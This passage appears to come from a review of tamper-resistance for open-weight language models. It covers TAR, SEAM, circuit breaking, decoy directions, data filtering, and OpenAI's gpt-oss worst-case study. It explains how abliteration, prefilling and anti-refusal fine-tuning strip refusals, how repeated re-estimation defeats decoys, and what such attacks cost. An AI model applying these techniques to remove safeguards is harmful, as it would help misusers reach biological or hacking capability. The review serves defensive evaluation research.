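where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ for a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after it. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers harmful answers, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model loses ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The average covers only the attacks that the developer chose to simulate. Nothing in the objective rewards resistance to any other attack.

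SEAM, another defence, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers (the direction in which that error rises fastest) and $g_b$ the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, which changes the error on ordinary tasks by roughly

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b.$$

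SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. This makes their product negative and the change positive, so each step towards harmful compliance reduces the model's general competence. But the approximation is accurate only near the starting weights, and it assumes that the attacker fine-tunes the model.

A third method, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, so that the model cannot make use of them.

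### Steps, examples and tokens

Researchers report resistance in several units. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and the training program calculates it from a batch of examples. Tokens are the word fragments that make up the text. The three are related by

$$\text{tokens} = \text{steps} \times \text{examples per step} \times \text{tokens per example}.$$

Two attacks with the same number of steps can train a model on very different amounts of text. In a hypothetical attack of 500 steps with 16 examples per step, the model would train on 1.2 million tokens if the examples were short answers of 150 tokens. If they were 2,000-token passages from scientific papers, it would train on 16 million tokens, about 13 times as many.

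Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, tests by other teams found that the best resistance lasted only around several hundred training steps. This is the main discrepancy in the field. Part of it could come from the units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step make 625 steps. But *Deep Ignorance*, which reviews much of the same literature, puts the limit for earlier methods at dozens or hundreds of examples, so a large gap remains even when both figures are given in examples.

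### How small changes overturn a result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined published defences, including TAR, and found that small changes to the test could reverse the result. Sometimes repeating the original attack with a different random seed, the number that determines such things as the order of the training examples, was enough.

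Random seeds matter for the same reason that repeated jailbreak attempts do. If an attack breaks a defence with 20% of seeds, a team that runs it three times will never break the defence about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and may report that the defence holds. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Defenders tend to test against attacks that resemble the ones they trained against. Casper and colleagues think training against a wider range of attacks might help, but they say some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough with any method applied after the main training.

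Outside tests can err in the opposite direction, making a defence look weaker than it is. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared their defence with several older ones, including circuit breaking. Against one kind of tampering, circuit breaking cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 91% to 78% on Qwen3-8B. They used a Llama version released by circuit breaking's inventors, but had to train the Qwen version themselves, and they tried only three to five configurations per defence. Circuit breaking may transfer badly between models, or Muhamed and colleagues may have tuned it less well than its inventors did. The inventors of a defence have a reason to tune it carefully and attack it lightly, while competitors have a reason to do the opposite.

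### Tampering without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two kinds of tampering that involve no fine-tuning and take less compute. Abliteration removes a direction in the model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues. Both were well known, but nobody had systematically tried them on these safeguards. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the BeaverTails benchmark to which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer.

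| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

SEAM did almost nothing against abliteration, which is unsurprising because SEAM is designed to counter training on harmful data, and abliteration involves no such training. TAR did much better, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. On another benchmark, HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues give TAR's failure rate under abliteration as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

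The figures also depend on how hard the attacker searches. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of abliteration on each request and counted the safeguard as having failed if any variant worked. SEAM's failure rate on BeaverTails was 4% with one variant picked at random, 58% with one variant that had done well on a separate set of requests, and 73% with the full search.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar results for three other models, one of which had a self-destructing safeguard like SEAM. It recommends testing at the level of prompts, activations and weights before any release, since an attacker will presumably start with whatever takes the fewest resources.

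Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which adds simulated abliteration to the training objective and can be combined with existing defences. They report that it lowers the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20%. An attack that worked 73% of the time would still work more than half the time, whether that reduction is in percentage points or proportional. ART also adds only one attack to those rehearsed in training, so it still has TAR's basic weakness.

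### Decoys

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which a group at Carnegie Mellon University published in September 2026, is a defense against abliteration, an attack that removes a model's refusal direction. The attacker finds this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. DDO edits a few of the model's neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large, irrelevant signal. The attacker then finds and removes this decoy, and the model mostly continues to refuse harmful requests.

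Suppose that refusal contributes 1 unit to the difference between the two sets of activations, and the decoy adds 10 units at right angles to it. The direction the attacker finds then overlaps with the refusal direction by only $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.10$, on a scale where 1 means that the two coincide. Removing it leaves about 99% of the refusal signal in place. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind,

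$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{r}{\sigma - s},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the decoy, $s$ the strength of everything else in the difference, and $r$ the part of $s$ that lies along the refusal direction. With $\sigma = 10$ and $r = s = 1$ the bound is 0.11, close to the exact figure.

DDO cut the success rate of standard abliteration on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% on models from six families. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU (the type of chip that trains and runs AI models), so DDO needs 30 to 450 times less compute per configuration than the trained defences in the comparison. DDO also scored 92% on a test of whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound alarming, while LAT, one of the trained defences, scored only 21%.

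However, the bound covers only a single fixed estimate, and an attacker can remove the decoy and estimate again. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of this, DDO's worst-case failure rate rose to 65%. The best of the trained defences reached 58%, so DDO did about as well as more compute-intensive defences, but all of them failed more than half the time in the worst case. An automated tool that directly edits the weights succeeded 18% of the time against DDO, compared with 89% against the undefended model and 1.3% against the best of the trained defences on that test.

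DDO's threat model also leaves out two obvious kinds of attacker. It excludes anyone who fine-tunes the model, on the grounds that ready-made abliteration tools are the most accessible way to remove refusals. It also excludes anyone who has a copy of the model from before the edit, so DDO cannot protect a model whose original weights are already in circulation. Only DDO's inventors appear to have published tests of it.

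### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data limits what an attacker gains by removing a model's refusals, because the model lacks the knowledge to give useful answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, the fullest test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models used the same architecture, so differences between them should mostly reflect the data.

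The filter first uses a keyword list to flag documents that contain at least two suspect terms. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, can then restore the harmless ones to the training data. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. In the weaker version, they used it only for the final stage of training, where it lowered the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier added 0.83% to the computing operations that training required. A complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

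O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice proxy benchmark that Che and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so O'Brien's team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this harder version. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, filtering helped, but circuit breaking did slightly better. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

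O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant throughout, and the team reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, so that number does not mark a breaking point. It also comes from the paper presenting the defence, and outside tests have repeatedly lowered such figures. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their attacks strong and released the models so that others can attack them, but they acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more.

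A bigger reservation is that the models were small, handled only text and had not been trained as assistants. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original benchmark, which left it weaker than other open models of its size. A larger model might infer more from whatever gets past the filter. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data.

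### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, models trained on filtered data performed well, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. However, no model, even with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

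How much this weakens filtering depends on what the model is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for isolated facts but less convincing for a long project, where the difficulty lies in knowing what to look for and how to combine it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of language models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model with web access would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one.

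O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, aiming to do more than keep them ignorant. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology taught the models enough to guess better.

### Where filtering works less well

How well filtering works seems to depend on what the developer is trying to remove. Two other groups filtered toxic and generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes less robust to jailbreaks than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can remove scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model can learn to be rude, or to go along with a request, from almost anywhere in the training data, because neither requires any particular fact. This is still a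 hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. It implies that filtering is of little use against misuse that takes no special expertise, such as harassment.

Results differ even within biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) studied models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Their developers have left data on some viruses out of training as a precaution. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the filtered models' internal representations already contained some relevant information. One plausible reason is that related organisms share much of their biology, so the remaining data reveals a good deal about what is missing.

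Casper and colleagues think the evidence favours filters that cover a whole scientific domain over filters aimed at a niche topic. Filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, as the next section discusses. Models are still hard to compare because developers who say they filter their data seldom disclose how much they removed or how they checked the result.

### What 10,000 steps would cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. If that is the time for one run of 10,000 steps, each step took about six seconds. Assume also that a GPU rents for $3 an hour and that time rises in proportion to steps. The cost is then

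$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{steps} \times 6.1 \text{ seconds}}{3600} \times 2 \text{ GPUs} \times \$3.$$

| Resistance | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 5 minutes | $0.50 |
| 500 steps | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 5,000 steps | 8.5 hours | $51 |
| 10,000 steps | 17 hours | $102 |

On these assumptions, running 10,000 steps instead of several hundred costs about $100 more. A model ten times larger would take roughly ten times as much computing, or about $1,000 for the full attack. Neither sum would stop someone seriously trying to build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

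Training data, which Casper and colleagues thought might be the larger obstacle, does appear to cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack data from the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that good data for such an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert input, and that material more dangerous than a proxy would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that effort an attack needs. Once one person publishes the data or the altered model, others no longer have to assemble the data themselves.

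The need for expert knowledge protects only models trained on filtered data. An attacker who wants to remove refusals needs only examples of compliance, and a handful can be enough. If strength is measured in training steps, a tamper-resistant refusal safeguard and a filtered model can look equally strong, even though an attacker of the filtered model must also find out what the removed documents said.

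### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied data removal to a far larger model. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, Maier (2026) writes that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the further training scaled up. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks among the model's training exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

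Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal. The test measures whether a model can write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports these figures. Few developers have published such a comparison, and this one is useful even though the benchmark is Moonshot's own.

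The removal had a modest effect, preventing about a sixth of the increase in the model's score. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training added 47.7 points, and would have added 57.2 without the removal. An attacker might recover much of the difference by making more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, five attempts with the released model would succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the attacker would probably need more than five, but could easily keep trying. On cyber ranges, the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

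The 9.5-point difference looks more important given that other open-weight models are improving. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have been 4.8 points ahead of it without filtering, but the released version is 4.7 points behind. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because that aim is relative to other models, Moonshot can meet it with a model that solves four out of five exploit tasks.

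Neither the news reports nor Maier's more detailed account mentions any test of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability. There are reasons to expect it would. O'Brien and colleagues kept biology out of training from the beginning, whereas Moonshot started from an existing model that could already solve a third of the tasks. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and defensive security work, and Casper and colleagues regard filtering for such intertwined abilities as an open question. Training data for hacking is probably easier to find than for biology, because software flaws are often disclosed publicly. The model's size may be a greater obstacle, since fine-tuning nearly 3 trillion parameters takes far more than two rented GPUs.

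## Worst-case training before release: the gpt-oss study

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with models people could already use. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not report only how often the released model refuses harmful requests, because a determined attacker will alter the model before using it.

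The study tested both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, but it could keep safeguards around that product. It could not do that with gpt-oss, so it wanted to know whether fine-tuning could push the model to High. It also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open-weight models already offered.

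### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker who has good training software, can gather specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it a good deal further. They are much stronger than the attacker in *Deep Ignorance*, whose attacks would cost roughly $100 in rented computing.

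The threat model still leaves some people out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI treated that case as out of scope.

OpenAI used two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Capability training aimed to make the model better at a dangerous subject, either biology or hacking. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. OpenAI started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and used the same software that it uses to train its own reasoning models. It trained the biology version on specialist questions, with access to a web browser, and the hacking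 version on security exercises. It did not release either version.

Anti-refusal training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and with only light tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the small models in TamperBench lost much of their ability along with their refusals, but a well-equipped attacker can evidently avoid that loss.

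Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so a score below o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below High too. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

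### Results in biology

The fine-tuned model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main tests and one point above o3 on the fourth.

| Test | What it covers | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
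| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

The long-form questions show how much capability refusals can hide. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline, which OpenAI put at roughly 20%.

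It did worse on lab procedures. TroubleshootingBench consists of questions about 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as the threshold. No model reached it. No model reached the median expert score of 42% on ProtocolQA either, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at this skill.

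SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. The DeepSeek comparison is a little uncertain because the software that connected that model to the browser may have affected its score. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual probing and, according to OpenAI's model card, found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

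### Half the biology data

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, whereas it should have fallen behind if the reduction had worked.

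This result suggests that filtering out part of the data on a subject has little effect, but it doesn't settle whether removing the subject entirely would work. OpenAI kept about half of the data in question, and a model can probably learn most facts from half of the documents that mention them. The two OpenAI models also presumably differed in other ways that could have masked a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed all flagged documents and compared models that otherwise had the same design.

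Wallace and colleagues also draw a more hopeful conclusion. If halving the data weakened the model so little, an attacker may gain little by restoring it. But they did not try restoring the data, and elsewhere they list it as a way an attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

### Results in hacking

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no sign that the model used its browser to cheat.

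Fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, the version fine-tuned for hacking scored three percentage points below o3. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it generate several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither method improved the score by more than four points.

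Without hints, every model scored 0% on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to chain several steps together. OpenAI rated four of the five easy. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints allowed some successes, but the model card reports that no model completed any range even with hints. The two documents give results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

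Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why the training helped much less here than in biology. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. The fine-tuned model didn't open the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so a little more practice on security exercises made little difference.

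That explanation also means the result may not hold for later models. If general weaknesses held this model back, a later model without them could be much better at hacking even without malicious training.

### Hundreds of attempts

An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

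That number is far higher than the usual formula for repeated tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, would give. The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success per try on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, so its average success rate on the first try is 25.5%. The table compares the formula's prediction from that average with what would actually happen.

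| Tries per task | Predicted by the formula | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 54.7% |
| 69 | about 100% | 75.0% |

After five tries the model has solved nearly all of the easy tasks. Further tries help almost exclusively with the hard ones, where each has a 1% chance, so reaching 75% takes 69 tries instead of 5. For $n$ tasks with different success rates $p_i$, the expected share solved within $k$ tries is the average of the separate curves,

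$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

With more than one try, this is always lower than the formula's prediction from the average rate, unless all the tasks are equally hard.

Wallace and colleagues allow for diminishing returns by adding an exponent:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones. The paper describes $\alpha$ as capturing the correlation between attempts. Differences in difficulty between tasks produce such a correlation even if the attempts at each task are independent, because a failed attempt suggests that the task is hard.

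The adjusted formula is still risky to extrapolate. Fitted to the results for 1 and 10 tries in the example above, it gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.43 and predicts that the model will reach 75% after 37 tries, when the true number is 69. It also assumes that the score eventually approaches 100%. If the hard tasks were impossible for the model, the score would never rise above 50%. OpenAI's model card describes 16 tries per challenge, so if the estimate rests on a similar number, 367 is far beyond the data. The estimate is best read as meaning that the model would need hundreds of tries, if it could reach the target at all.

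Whether needing hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues note that someone looking for flaws in open-source code can fail in private as often as the budget allows, while someone attacking a live network risks detection with each failure. This suggests that a single-attempt score understates the risk more for open-source code than for live networks.

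Retrying also requires some way to recognise a success. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a person with hundreds of different answers about a lab procedure would have to know which one was right. When the researchers took the most common of several answers on the tacit knowledge test, the score did not improve.

### From test scores to marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing it. But they maliciously fine-tuned only their own model, and the models they compared it with in their main biology tests also lacked a browser.

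This probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead. Let $M$ be the measured lead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss over an untouched rival. If the same attacker could add $r$ points to the rival, and could get $u$ more points out of gpt-oss than the researchers did, then

$$\text{true lead} = M + u - r.$$

The measured lead is too high if $r$ is larger than $u$, which seems likely because gpt-oss had received a lot of this training and its rivals had received none. But $u$ is not zero either. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were basic, and that a better set-up might have achieved more than their "worst case". Only $u$ affects the estimate of absolute risk, so any error there can only be an underestimate.

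The researchers also made a more equal comparison, using gpt-oss as released, without malicious training or a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Together, the two comparisons are fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was a small step up from other open-weight models.

The comparison with closed models is harder to interpret. An open-weight model is useful to a misuser mainly because it helps with requests that a closed model refuses. Most of the tests were harmless proxies that closed models will answer, so they cannot measure this advantage. One outside reviewer suggested scoring closed models' refusals as zero, then seeing how much of the gap gpt-oss could fill. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models hardly ever refused the proxy questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is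 a fair reason not to run it on those questions, but the study still leaves this part of marginal risk unmeasured.

The release of other open-weight models during the study also affected its conclusion. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight comparison when the study began. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI cites them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance biological capability. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then and tested neither. The estimated marginal risk therefore shrank during the study without any change to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also watch absolute risk, because a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to High capability.

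The comparison models are now old. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. Open-weight models have also advanced, as the next section describes. The study's finding that every model was well below High in hacking was true in mid-2025. A developer could reuse the study's method today, but "below o3" would no longer be a useful standard of safety.

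### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the study's methods before publication. The reviewers initially saw a draft with results for o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried the procedure first. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations. By OpenAI's count it adopted nine of them, although METR's own table adds up to eight.

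| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more capability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Information and criteria | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six recommendations it had marked as urgent and partly addressed the sixth. In response to the recommendations, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and tested all the models again. It also added training data on faulty lab procedures to make the evaluation a fairer test of the fine-tuned model's weakest skill.

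The unresolved item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI replied it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose what they were or how it chose them.

The missing thresholds matter because the verdict can depend on which expert baseline is used. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the 80th percentile of individual PhD holders (63%), but none beat the experts' most common answers (80%). METR writes that o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of the four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If so, whether a model counted as High could depend largely on that one test of 108 questions. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check OpenAI's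 scores but not whether those scores justify the "below High" classification.

METR conducted its review under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did have it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from a passage about the thresholds.

### Who has run such a test since

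Casper and colleagues knew of no other test like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, but at least one developer has since reported a similar one. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and a smaller version in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models and, according to the company, gave no new help with these tasks.

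Thinking Machines' account covers less than OpenAI's did. It describes removing refusals but no training to make the models more capable, and it gives no scores for the altered models, so its finding that they showed little extra capability is hard to interpret. The models may have contained little information useful to an attacker, or the tests may have consisted mostly of questions the original models would have answered anyway. The company also had outside organisations test the models, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking.

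Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its tests of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and leaves such tests for future work. That assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, since one expert can alter the model and upload the result for everyone else.

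The omission also makes Meta's comparison less certain. Given ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta's testers noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave only general advice instead of attempting a challenge, which they thought might be a "soft refusal". If so, the score understates what an attacker could already get from gpt-oss and makes Code World Model look riskier than it is by comparison. Any soft refusals by Code World Model would make it look less risky. Fine-tuning both models to comply would have removed the ambiguity.

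Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards. The framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI describes worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release. In their account of the GLM-5.3 release in that framework, Tse and colleagues mention only "safety evaluations" and don't say whether these included fine-tuning.

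Developers can still decide whether to run such a test and how much of it to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. According to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, developers measure safety privately against their own standards and have no obligation to publish the results.

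## Comparing open and closed models on dangerous tasks

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, a closed model it had released less than four months earlier. Outside evaluators now compare many developers' models in the same way. They usually report a capability lag in days or months, and the best evidence is on hacking.

### Turning scores into months

An evaluator gives open and closed models the same tasks under the same conditions and keeps track of the best closed score so far. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date $t_{\text{open}}$ and scores $s$. If $C(t)$ is the best score of any closed model available by date $t$, then

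$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{t : C(t) \ge s\}.$$

The last term is the first date on which a closed model scored at least $s$.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model, had reached that level 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the result depends on the date of measurement.

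The release date can be ambiguous too. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights about two weeks later. The later date matters more for misuse, because Moonshot controlled access until then.

A lag can be measured only once it is over. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. When o1-preview appeared in September 2024, a defender could only have guessed that number. For a capability that no open-weight model has matched yet, only the minimum lag is known. Estimates that include only completed catch-ups leave out such cases, so they are too short if some capabilities are much harder to copy than others. Chance tends to make estimates too long. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and evaluators typically test more closed models than open ones, so the closed crossing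 date tends to be a little too early.

For misuse, the lag between closed and open models measures how long a capability exists only behind a developer's controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities announced in April 2026. Selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

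Open models' lag behind closed ones delays misuse by the same amount of time only if the closed models' controls work, because someone who can jailbreak a closed model does not have to wait for an open one. Evaluators usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so they compare open models with a version that can do more than the one the public can normally use.

### AISI's estimate of July 2026

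The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, its candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

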